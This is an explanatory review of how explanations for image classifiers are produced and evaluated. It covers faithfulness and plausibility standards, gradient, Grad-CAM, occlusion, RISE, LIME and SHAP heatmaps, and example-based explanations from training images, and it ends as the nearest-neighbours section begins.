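# Comparing explanation methods for image classifiers: heatmaps, training examples, human raters and faithfulness

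## What counts as an explanation, and the standards for judging one

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes a picture, scores each label in a fixed set, such as "husky", "wolf" and "school bus", and outputs the label with the highest score. It gives no reason for its answer. Over the past decade, researchers in explainable AI (XAI) have devised many methods for supplying one, but they have made less progress on how to tell a good explanation from a bad one. People can like an explanation, and even make better decisions with it, even if it has little to do with what the network computed.

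### From pixels to a label

A picture enters the classifier as a grid of numbers. ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, takes 224 by 224 pixels with three numbers each (for red, green and blue), so about 150,000 numbers in all. These pass through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, sums the products and applies some simple non-linear step, such as replacing negative values with zero. Near the end, a layer puts out 2,048 numbers, which make up the picture's feature vector. The final layer holds a separate list of 2,048 weights for every label, and the score for label $c$ is

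$$s_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c$$

where $h$ is the feature vector, $w_c$ the list of weights for that label and $b_c$ a constant. The standard version has 1,000 labels and so produces 1,000 scores.

Anyone with the model file can read all of its roughly 25 million weights. But training adjusted them only to get the labels right on a large collection of pictures, and nobody assigned a meaning to entry 731 of the feature vector. It may respond to fur, to snow, or to some mixture that has no name. A printout of all the arithmetic would be a complete account of why a picture got its label, but it would be useless to a reader. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) treats the full list of parameters as the extreme case of an explanation that is entirely accurate but too complex to understand.

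A classifier can give correct answers for a bad reason. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained one to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it answered "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose. It therefore labelled a husky in snow as a wolf, but its accuracy would look excellent on photographs with the same bias as the training set. Ribeiro and colleagues made the classifier bad on purpose, to test whether explanations would help people notice the fault. It is a useful test case because the true reason for its answers is known, unlike for most classifiers in use.

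### Kinds of explanation

In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) define an explanation as a presentation of some aspect of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms that a human can understand. This definition is deliberately broad, and researchers still haven't agreed on a much narrower one. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 617 recent machine-learning papers on the subject and found that only 11% formally defined what they were trying to achieve.

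Some explanations cover a single prediction (local) and others describe a whole model (global). For the wolf classifier, "it goes by the snow" is a global explanation, and marking the snow in one photograph is a local one. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, suggest that a person looking for bias may need a global explanation, while a person who wants a justification for one decision needs a local one. In practice most methods explain single predictions, and the user has to infer the general rule from several of them.

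Explanations take several forms. A heatmap is an overlay that gives each pixel or region a number for how much it counted towards the label. For the misread husky, it should highlight the snow. An example-based explanation shows other images, usually from the training set, as the reason for the label, which in this case would be wolves in snow. The examples may be nearest neighbours, which are the training images whose feature vectors are most similar to the picture's, or prototypes, which are images or image patches that stand for a class or a typical part of it. A concept explanation gives the amount that a named property, such as "snow" or "pointed ears", contributed to the score. A counterfactual image is an altered copy of the picture that gets a different label, such as the same husky on grass, which the classifier labels correctly.

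Heatmaps belong to feature attribution, the family of explanation methods people mostly use. Of 34 researchers and practitioners who answered a questionnaire from Moshkovitz and colleagues, 71% had worked with feature attribution in a recent project, and between them they named 16 techniques. Only 9% had used methods that trace an output back to training data.

Any of these forms can be post-hoc, meaning that a researcher computes the explanation for a trained classifier without changing the classifier. The alternative is a model that is interpretable by design, so that the explanation is part of the calculation. A prototype network, for example, computes its score for "wolf" from the similarity between patches of the new picture and stored prototypes of wolves, and it can display exactly those patches. Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer interpretable models where they are feasible, but point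 out that for many modern networks nobody knows how to build one.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that researchers should test in the same way as any post-hoc method. Recent evidence from image classifiers supports their argument. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, examined five classifiers that justify their answers by pointing to parts of an object. All five are vision transformers, networks that cut a picture into patches and mix information between the patches at every layer, so the numbers stored at a bird's wing also carry information about its beak and the background. When the researchers processed each part alone, accuracy on a set of 200 bird species fell by 33 points for the least affected classifiers and from 82.5% to 0.7% for the most affected.

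Some of that drop could be because the networks had not been trained on this kind of input. Retraining the last layers on isolated parts brought one classifier back to 85.1%, close to its original 88.8%, though the worst reached only 15.4%. A second test is harder to explain this way. When Tomczyk and colleagues painted over a part with the average colour, the classifiers still assigned it between 66% and 86% of its original evidence, so most of that evidence did not come from the pixels shown.

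### Five standards

The simplest standard is preference, measured by asking people which of several explanations is better. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe a forced choice between two explanations as a basic, quantitative test of face validity.

An explanation's plausibility is how convincing it is to a person, and its faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the classifier used to reach its output. Jacovi and Goldberg, who write about language processing, argue that researchers constantly confuse the two and that this is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but false account of its basis.

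The same thing can happen with the wolf classifier. A correctly labelled photograph of a wolf in snow might have two heatmaps, one covering the muzzle and ears and the other covering the snow. Most people would presumably find the muzzle heatmap more convincing, but it is false because the classifier relies on the snow. The faithful heatmap looks like a malfunction, and a viewer who knows nothing else about the classifier cannot tell whether the heatmap or the classifier is wrong. Nauta and colleagues trace this difficulty through much of the earlier literature.

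This is why Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of any measurement of faithfulness. People who could check an explanation against the model's real reasoning would not need the explanation. Comparing a heatmap with a person's outline of the animal doesn't measure faithfulness either, because the outline shows what the classifier should have used. In a follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they go further and call the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

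A more practical standard is whether the explanation helps. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) calls this utility and distinguishes it from plausibility and faithfulness. For image classifiers, the usual measure is human-AI team accuracy, which is how often a person correctly accepts or rejects the classifier's answer after seeing it, sometimes with an explanation.

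Team accuracy can rise even when explanations are unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. An equivalent for images would be a heatmap that marks the animal when the label is correct and empty sky when it isn't. Faithfulness doesn't guarantee usefulness either. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of a heatmap that correctly marks a lesion the radiologist had already found on a mammogram, but doesn't help with the diagnosis or with what to do next.

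Simulatability is how well a person can predict the classifier's output, whether or not that output is correct, after studying explanations of it. If a classifier labels a husky in a snowfield "wolf" because of the snow, someone who has studied heatmaps highlighting snow should predict "wolf", while someone who has studied heatmaps highlighting the muzzle would wrongly predict "husky". Simulatability therefore penalises false explanations in a way that preference does not. It also penalises true explanations that are too complicated to learn from, so a low score alone doesn't show whether an explanation is false or just too complicated.

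If a heatmap were simply red for every "wolf" and blue for every "husky", a person who could see it while guessing the classifier's output would score perfectly without understanding how the classifier works. Colin and colleagues prevent this by showing explanations only while participants are learning and hiding them during the test.

Faithfulness remains the hardest of the five to pin down, because nobody has a standard definition of a network's "reasoning". Jacovi and Goldberg looked at how researchers test for it anyway and found three assumptions underneath, none of which they fully endorse:

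- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is then unfaithful.
- A model treats similar inputs alike if and only if its reasoning about them is similar. An explanation should then stay put when a trivial change to the picture leaves the output alone.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently. Erasing the parts that a heatmap ranks highest should then change the output.

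The wolf classifier shows why the first assumption is hard to test. A classifier that relies on snow and one that relies on muzzles would make the same predictions on any set of photographs where every wolf stands in snow and no husky does. Other photographs are needed to tell them apart, so "the same predictions" has to mean the same on all possible inputs, which no one can check. Jacovi and Goldberg also think it unproductive to ask for a simple pass or fail, because an explanation is an approximation that loses information, and a determined critic will always find an input on which it is inaccurate. They ask instead for degrees of faithfulness, for a particular model and task or for a particular region of inputs. Six years later, that request is still unmet. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that the common tests capture different things, and that a method can pass some and fail others.

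### Testing with people, and without

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels by how much they involve people. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. In human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one, such as making a forced choice between explanations or predicting the model's output. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a computed measure as a proxy for explanation quality. Most tests of faithfulness are functionally grounded.

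Each level has a drawback. Experts are scarce. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) aimed to recruit at least 30 medical professionals, and they cite a review in which earlier studies averaged 8.3 participants. Computed quantities are easier to obtain, and they avoid the human bias towards simple explanations that look as expected. But Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate after experiments with people have validated the kind of model in question, and researchers seldom work in that order.

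There is some dispute about how rarely explainable-AI papers test their explanations with people. The commonly cited figure, fewer than 1%, comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They spent three months with a professional librarian refining a search of Scopus, a large database of academic papers and preprints. The search found 18,254 papers with terms for explainability in the title or abstract. They kept the 253 in which a word like "human" or "user" came just before a word like "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". Three people scored each of these papers. Sixteen were off topic, 109 contained no test with people, and 128 did, which is 0.7% of the original 18,254.

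The second search is the weak point because it covered only titles and abstracts, and its list of phrases did not include "user study". A paper that described its experiment using phrases not on the list, or only in the body of the text, was counted as having none, so 0.7% is a lower bound. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would bring the share to only 7%.

Counts based on reading the papers themselves are higher. Nauta and colleagues read 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve major conferences between 2014 and 2020. They found user studies in 22% of the papers, but fewer than a quarter of those studies involved experts in the field of application. In a third of the papers, the only evidence was examples that looked reasonable. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to read their 617 papers, from three machine-learning conferences, and found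 user studies in 11%. For papers on the subject at the 2025 meeting of CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, they found 19%. On this evidence, roughly one or two in ten is a better estimate for research at the main conferences. That is still low compared with the 56% of the 617 papers that claimed to test faithfulness.

Some of the human tests are also weak. Suh and colleagues found human tests in 128 papers, but 13 of those papers didn't state how many people took part. Many others asked participants only whether they thought the method was explainable, or whether it was better than a clearly inferior alternative.

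## How heatmap explanations are computed

Heatmaps would be easy to compute if image classifiers were linear. The score for a label would be a weighted sum of the pixel values, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, and pixel $i$ would contribute exactly $w_i x_i$. In a real network, the effect of one pixel depends on what the others show, so there are many defensible ways to divide the score among the pixels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) compares the main methods and concludes that none is free of assumptions. Each depends on choices such as what it means for part of a picture to be absent, or which altered pictures to compare with the original.

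In the formulas below, $f(x)$ is the score that a trained classifier gives picture $x$ for one chosen label.

### Gradient methods

The cheapest heatmap uses the gradient, which is the list of rates at which the score changes as each pixel value changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, reasoned that even a very non-linear function is roughly linear close to a given picture, so the gradient can stand in for the weights $w_i$. A pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ has three colour values $r$ and therefore three derivatives. They kept the largest and ignored its sign:

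$$M_{ij} = \max_r \left| \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ijr}} \right|$$

Plain saliency computes all of the roughly 150,000 derivatives of the score with respect to the pixel values in a single backward pass through the network, the same calculation used in training. The map shows where a small change would affect the score most, not how much each pixel contributed to it.

Plain saliency maps are also grainy, with bright pixels scattered all over the picture. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, looked for a cause by shifting a picture very slightly in a random direction. A person could not see the change and the classifier kept giving the right label, but the derivatives for a single pixel swung sharply along the way. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the picture $n$ times and averages the resulting maps:

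$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range made the maps look better, and that the maps hardly changed beyond 50 samples. They judged the maps by appearance because they had no correct map to compare with. They acknowledge that the grain could accurately reflect what the network does, in which case smoothing would hide it.

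SmoothGrad also introduces some noise of its own, because the noise it adds to an image can push a nearly white pixel past white, to a value that no photograph contains. *AdaptGrad* (2024) measures this by the probability that a sample falls outside the valid range, and reports values as high as 12.6%.

A more basic problem is that the gradient is zero wherever the score has levelled off. Take a classifier with one pixel and the score $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$, which rises until $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so plain saliency gives the pixel no importance, even though setting the pixel to 0 would lower the score from 1 to 0. SmoothGrad barely helps here. If pixel values run from 0 to 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 20% of that range, only about 0.6% of the samples fall below $x = 1$, where the gradient is 1, so the average gradient is about 0.006.

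Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the same function to motivate Integrated Gradients. Their method needs a baseline $x'$, a picture that stands for the absence of any content, usually a black one. It adds up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the picture:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

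With a black baseline, the pictures along this line are the original photo at increasing brightness. In the one-pixel example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half, so the pixel gets $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, which equals the rise in the score, $f(2) - f(0) = 1$.

This agreement is called completeness, and it holds for any picture and almost any network. The attributions of all the pixels sum to the change in score from the baseline, $\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$. Users can also use completeness to check the computation. A computer has to approximate the integral with a finite number of steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the right total. They advise using more steps if the sum is further off.

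They also require that two networks with the same outputs on all inputs get the same attributions, which is close to the first assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found behind tests of faithfulness. Integrated Gradients meets this requirement because it uses only the function's gradients. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass the score backwards through the layers by special rules, do not meet it.

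### The choice of baseline

Completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions relative to a baseline, which someone has to choose. In the one-pixel example, a baseline of 1 instead of 0 would also satisfy completeness, but the pixel's attribution would be 0 because the function is flat between 1 and 2.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions divide up roughly the whole score. They add that the baseline should also contain no signal. Someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" was zero, but with that photograph as the baseline, the heatmap might show traces of the alteration. A black image and an image of pure noise both contain no signal. One reason they give for choosing black is about appearance, since the heatmap may then show edges more cleanly.

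With a black baseline, black pixels get zero attribution even if the network relies on them, because the formula multiplies by $(x_i - x'_i)$, the difference between the pixel and the baseline. Smilkov and colleagues describe the equivalent problem in methods that multiply the gradient by the picture. If black is coded as 0, these methods can never highlight a black ball on a white background. With a white baseline, pure white snow would get no attribution, although the wolf classifier relies on snow.

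Sarpong and Commey also list other baselines, including the average of all training pictures, a blurred copy of the picture, and a set of real pictures whose results the user averages. Averaging over many baselines avoids singling out one colour, but the heatmap then shows why this picture scores higher than a typical one, which may not be what the user wanted to know.

### Activation methods

In a convolutional network, a layer produces a stack of grids called activation maps, each showing where a pattern occurs in the image. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 maps of 7 by 7 cells. Averaging each map gives one of the 2,048 numbers in the feature vector.

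Grad-CAM combines the maps into one heatmap. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, first compute the gradient of the score with respect to every cell of every map $A^k$. They average the gradients within each map to get one weight per map, then add up the weighted maps and set negative values to zero:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

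$Z$ is the number of cells in a map. The final step, ReLU, keeps only evidence in favour of the label. The software then stretches the small grid over the whole picture. Each cell of a 7-by-7 grid covers 32 by 32 pixels, which is why Grad-CAM heatmaps look like soft blobs.

The method is well justified for ResNet-50 because the score is a weighted sum of the map averages plus a constant $b$. Every cell in a map therefore has the same gradient, so averaging the gradients loses no information. Before the ReLU, the heatmap's values sum exactly to the score minus $b$.

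In older networks such as VGG, later layers can treat each cell differently, so averaging the gradients causes errors. Suppose a map has two cells, top and bottom, both with the value 1, and the later layers use only the top one. The gradients are 1 and 0, their average is 0.5, and Grad-CAM gives both cells 0.5. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, skip the averaging and multiply each cell by its own gradient, which gives the correct 1 and 0. They note that Grad-CAM's averaging often makes highlighted areas bigger and smoother, so readers may not recognize the error.

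Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a VGG-style network to demonstrate the problem. They fixed at zero every weight leading from the bottom 9 of the 14 rows in its last activation maps. The trained network still had the right label among its top five for 87.0% of pictures, and Grad-CAM still highlighted areas at the bottom that could not have affected the score. Most of the related methods they examined share this flaw because they also use one weight per map, but HiResCAM does not.

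Their network also shows that a cell corresponds only loosely to a place in the picture. They cut off 9 of 14 rows of cells, but only the bottom 54 of 224 rows of pixels, or 24% of the picture, had no influence on the output. Each cell in the last layer draws on a wide patch of the picture, so cells further up still received information from the pixels below them. HiResCAM can identify the cells that the network used, but not the exact pixels that influenced those cells.

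Grad-CAM++ is a variant for pictures with several objects of the same kind. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, give an example with three maps of 80 cells, in which an object activates 15 cells of one map, 4 of another and 2 of the third. With a gradient of 1 in each active cell, Grad-CAM's weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the small objects almost disappear. They therefore replaced the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients:

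$$w_k = \sum_{i,j}\alpha^k_{ij}\,\text{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big), \qquad \alpha^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{2 + \sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}}$$

The second formula is a simplification by Lerma and Lucas (2022) in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*. They doubt that the new weights do anything useful, and point out that the equation from which Chattopadhyay and colleagues derived them has infinitely many solutions. The sum in the denominator is usually tiny compared with 2, so nearly all the weights are about ½. For one picture, most lay between 0.48 and 0.53. Occasionally the denominator comes close to zero and the weight becomes huge. Over 10,000 pictures, the weights ranged from about −1.4 million to 560,000. Apart from these cases, Grad-CAM++ gives nearly the same heatmaps as Grad-CAM with the negative gradients left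 out, and some software already computes that version under the name Grad-CAM.

All of these methods also require a choice of layer. Selvaraju and colleagues used the last convolutional layer because they expected it to offer the best compromise between recognising objects and locating them. Earlier layers have finer grids, often 56 by 56, but they respond to edges and textures, and their heatmaps are noisy. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) multiply heatmaps from early layers by those from deeper ones to get a map that is sharp and specific to the label. They have in mind uses such as dermatology, where the exact border of a skin lesion matters.

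### Removal methods

A more direct approach is to hide part of the picture and see what happens to the score. It needs no access to the inside of the network. Suppose a photograph has just two regions, a husky's head and the background, and the classifier gives these scores for "husky":

| Visible | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither region | 0.1 |
| Head only | 0.6 |
| Background only | 0.2 |
| Both regions | 0.9 |

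Occlusion hides one region at a time and records the drop in the classifier's score, $a_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } i)$. Here the head gets $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$ and the background gets $0.9 - 0.6 = 0.3$. Zeiler and Fergus used this kind of test in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) to find which parts of a picture mattered for its label. The usual version slides a square over the picture. Moving a 64-by-64-pixel square 8 pixels at a time over a 224-by-224 picture takes 441 runs of the classifier.

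The size of the square affects the result, and occlusion can miss evidence that appears twice. If either of a husky's ears is enough for a high score, hiding one ear doesn't change the score, so the heatmap assigns zero importance to both.

RISE avoids this by hiding many parts at once, at random. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, generate thousands of masks $M_n$, multiply the picture by each, and average the masks with the resulting scores as weights:

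$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\,N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_n)\, M_n(\lambda)$$

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that, apart from the blurring of mask edges, the value at pixel $\lambda$ is the average score when that pixel is visible. In the husky example, this average is $(0.6 + 0.9)/2 = 0.75$ for the head and $(0.2 + 0.9)/2 = 0.55$ for the background. These values are only meaningful in comparison with each other, since a third region with no effect would still get 0.45, the average of all four scores.

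In RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues draw each mask as a 7-by-7 grid of random zeros and ones, enlarge it smoothly and shift it by a random amount. Masking single pixels independently could change the classifier's output for reasons unrelated to the image's content, and there would be far too many possible masks to sample well. They still needed 4,000 masks per picture for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, and some maps had background noise from the sampling. In one example, ResNet-50 detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

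Extremal perturbation replaces random masks with a search for the best one. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, fix the share $a$ of the picture that stays visible, blur the rest, and look for the mask with the highest score:

$$m_a = \arg\max_{m:\ \text{area}(m) = a} f(m \otimes x)$$

They repeat this for areas between 5% and 80% and report the smallest area whose score reaches a chosen threshold. The resulting region is sufficient for the label, and it depends on the threshold. For the husky, the head alone reaches a score of 0.5, but a score of 0.8 requires both regions.

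An unrestricted search tends to find speckled masks that exploit quirks of the network. Fong and colleagues therefore allow only smooth masks, which prevents most of this exploitation but also rules out any correct explanation made up of fine detail. The search is also slow, taking 1,600 steps for each of six mask areas.

Every removal method must hide pixels somehow, so these methods also face the baseline problem. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may mistake an oval region on a plain grey canvas for a balloon. Blurring creates fewer false shapes, but a good classifier can often infer the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) fills the hidden region with content from an image generator, on the grounds that greyed-out pictures are unrealistic. The result looks more natural,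 but the scores then depend on what the generator produces.

### LIME, Anchor and SHAP

LIME, the method that *Why Should I Trust You?* introduced, also hides parts of the picture, but it then fits a simple model to the scores. It works in three steps:

1. A segmentation algorithm divides the picture into superpixels, which are patches of adjoining, similar pixels.
2. LIME greys out random sets of superpixels and runs the classifier on each altered picture $z$.
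3. It fits a linear model $g(z') = w_0 + w \cdot z'$, where $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros for which superpixels are visible. The fit minimises $\sum_z \pi(z)\,(f(z) - g(z'))^2$, and the factor $\pi(z)$ gives more weight to pictures that are close to the original.

The weights $w$ are the explanation, and LIME usually displays only the superpixels with the largest weights. For the husky, if each hidden region halves a picture's weight in the fit, the head gets 0.63 and the background 0.23. As the fit concentrates more on pictures close to the original, these values approach the occlusion results of 0.7 and 0.3. The method doesn't specify how quickly a picture's weight should fall with distance from the original.

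A list of visible superpixels can't express every reason for a label. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro". The colour covers the whole picture, so no set of superpixels explains the label. The linear model may also fit badly if the classifier is very non-linear even for images close to the original, though users can measure the fit.

LIME's explanation also depends on the segmentation. The default algorithm is Quick-Shift, according to *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019). It groups pixels by similarity and doesn't identify objects, so it may merge a white dog with the snow behind it. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that noise in an image can greatly change the sizes of the superpixels, and so the areas that LIME marks as important. Its method lets users draw the regions by hand, which helps but introduces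 their own ideas about what matters. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) notes that the linear fit uses only the list of visible regions, not the image itself. The fit therefore can't correct a poor segmentation.

Even with fixed superpixels, LIME can produce different explanations for the same picture because it samples at random. It typically uses about 50 superpixels and 1,000 samples, out of $2^{50}$, or roughly a million billion, possible combinations. If the scores scatter by 0.2 around the linear model's predictions, 1,000 equally weighted samples determine each superpixel's weight to within roughly 0.013. But if the 50 weights add up to 0.9, their average is only 0.018. The strongest few superpixels should therefore be stable, while the order of the rest could easily change from run to run. Drawing more samples is a better remedy than fixing the random seed, which makes the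 result repeatable but no more accurate.

Anchor, a later method by the same three researchers, replaces the weights with a rule. It looks for a small set of superpixels that, when left visible, preserve the classifier's label in nearly all altered versions of the picture, typically 95%. If the classifier picks "husky" whenever that label's score is above 0.5, the head is an anchor because the score is 0.6 or 0.9 when the head is visible, but the background is not an anchor because the score drops to 0.2 without the head. The rule is easier to apply to new cases than a list of weights, but it doesn't show whether one part of the anchor matters more than another.

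Anchor's results can also vary between runs. It uses random samples to estimate whether a set of superpixels meets the 95% threshold, so a set whose true rate is close to the threshold may pass in one run and fail in the next. It builds the set step by step, so a different early choice can lead to a different final set. If two separate parts of the picture are each sufficient, both results may be correct.

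SHAP starts from a formula in game theory, the Shapley value, for dividing the proceeds of joint work among the participants. The regions of the picture are the participants, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the regions in $S$ are visible. The Shapley value of a region is the average amount that it adds to the score, over all orders in which the $M$ regions could be revealed:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(M - |S| - 1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

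With two regions there are only two orders. The head adds $0.6 - 0.1 = 0.5$ if it comes first and $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$ if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.6. The background adds 0.1 or 0.3, so its value is 0.2. The two values add up to 0.8, the difference between the full score of 0.9 and the score of 0.1 with both regions hidden. Shapley values are therefore complete, while the occlusion results of 0.7 and 0.3 are not, because they add up to 1.0.

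The two methods differ in how they assign the extra score that appears only when both regions are visible. The head alone adds 0.5 and the background alone adds 0.1, but together they add 0.8, which is 0.2 more than their sum. Occlusion counts this 0.2 in full for each region, because hiding either one removes it, while the Shapley value splits it equally between them. Both sets of numbers describe the classifier accurately. Occlusion's 0.7 is the right number for predicting what would happen if a branch covered the dog's head, while the Shapley values of 0.6 and 0.2 are right for dividing up the score without counting anything twice.

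Two methods can both satisfy completeness and still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues take the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$. Integrated Gradients gives the whole score of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value along the whole straight line from baseline to input and so determines the score. The Shapley value gives each input ½, because the score stays at 0 until both inputs rise above 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. Such differences are large with real data. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

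Lundberg and Lee (2017) prove in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the Shapley value is the only additive attribution that is complete (they say "locally accurate"), gives nothing to absent features, and never lowers a feature's share when the model changes to rely on it at least as much. Those who accept these conditions must use the Shapley formula, but they still have to choose how to define $v(S)$. One version fills the hidden regions from other pictures, whether or not they fit, and another fills them with what is likely given the visible regions. If one of the husky's eyes is hidden, the second version would almost always put an eye back, so hiding it would hardly change the score. The two versions agree only if the regions are statistically independent, which parts of a photograph are not.

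Exact Shapley values require the score for every combination of regions, which is infeasible to compute for 50 superpixels, let alone for single pixels. Lundberg and Lee's approximation, Kernel SHAP, is LIME with a different weighting. For 50 regions, a picture with only one region hidden or only one visible gets a weight of 0.02, while a picture with half of them hidden gets less than $10^{-15}$. LIME, in contrast, gives almost-empty pictures the least weight. With Kernel SHAP's weighting, and without LIME's preference for short explanations, the linear fit produces Shapley values if it covers all combinations. In practice Kernel SHAP samples them, so its results can also vary from run to run.

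### Heatmaps for vision transformers

Vision transformers, which process an image as patches, need few new heatmap methods. Occlusion, RISE, LIME and Kernel SHAP use only a classifier's inputs and outputs, so they work on transformers without changes. Gradient methods also work because transformers are differentiable. Domeniconi and colleagues ran Integrated Gradients, LIME, Kernel SHAP and five methods related to Grad-CAM on Swin-Tiny, a small vision transformer, and on three convolutional networks.

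Grad-CAM needs some adaptation for transformers. A transformer stores a list of numbers for each patch, so the software arranges these lists in patch order and treats them as a stack of activation maps. In Swin-Tiny, neighbouring patches merge between stages, so the grid shrinks from 56 by 56 to 7 by 7, much as in a convolutional network. In the original vision transformer, the final score depends only on one extra list that belongs to no patch. The patch lists from the last layer don't affect the score, so their gradients are zero and the user has to choose an earlier layer.

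For transformers, a quicker option is to display the attention weights, the numbers that control how much each patch draws on every other. These are easy to extract and often look sensible, but information also reaches the output by other routes. Sundararajan and colleagues made this objection in 2017 about language networks with attention, and it also applies to image transformers.

The mixing between patches also makes any heatmap built from internal activations harder to interpret. A cell in a convolutional network draws on a limited neighbourhood, at least in the early layers, but every patch in a standard vision transformer can draw on the whole image from the first layer on. A Grad-CAM map that highlights a bird's wing may therefore correctly identify which activations the network used without showing which pixels they came from, as with the part-based classifiers that Tomczyk and colleagues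 tested.

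## How training images are chosen as explanations

A few training photographs of wolves in snow can show where the classifier learned to link snow with wolves, while a heatmap of the misread husky can only mark the snow. To find such photographs, a method scores every training image for relevance to the picture in question and displays the highest-scoring ones. The score may measure how similar the two images are in the network's features, or how much the training image affected the output. Prototype methods instead select images that are typical of a whole class.

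### Origins in case-based reasoning

The idea of explaining a classification with training images comes from case-based reasoning, a branch of AI in which a program solves a new problem by retrieving similar past cases and reusing or adapting their solutions. The program can then explain its answer by showing those cases. In psychology, exemplar theory similarly holds that people categorise an object by comparing it with particular instances they remember, while prototype theory holds that they compare it with a typical member of the category. Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, point out that AI methods divide in the same way. Some search the whole training set, and others first reduce it to a few typical examples.

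Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, checked 1,102 search results and found 21 distinct systems that used past cases to explain a separate neural network. The earliest date from 1999, including one by Caruana and colleagues for a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. Their system compared the hidden-layer activations for a new patient with those for every past patient and retrieved the closest match. Most example-based explanations of image classifiers still work this way. In the mid-2000s, Nugent and Cunningham altered a case at random, fitted a linear model to the network's outputs, and used the coefficients to weight the features in the search. LIME used a similar fit about a decade later. Keane and Kenny found fewer than five papers that adequately tested with users whether the cases helped.

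### Nearest neighbours

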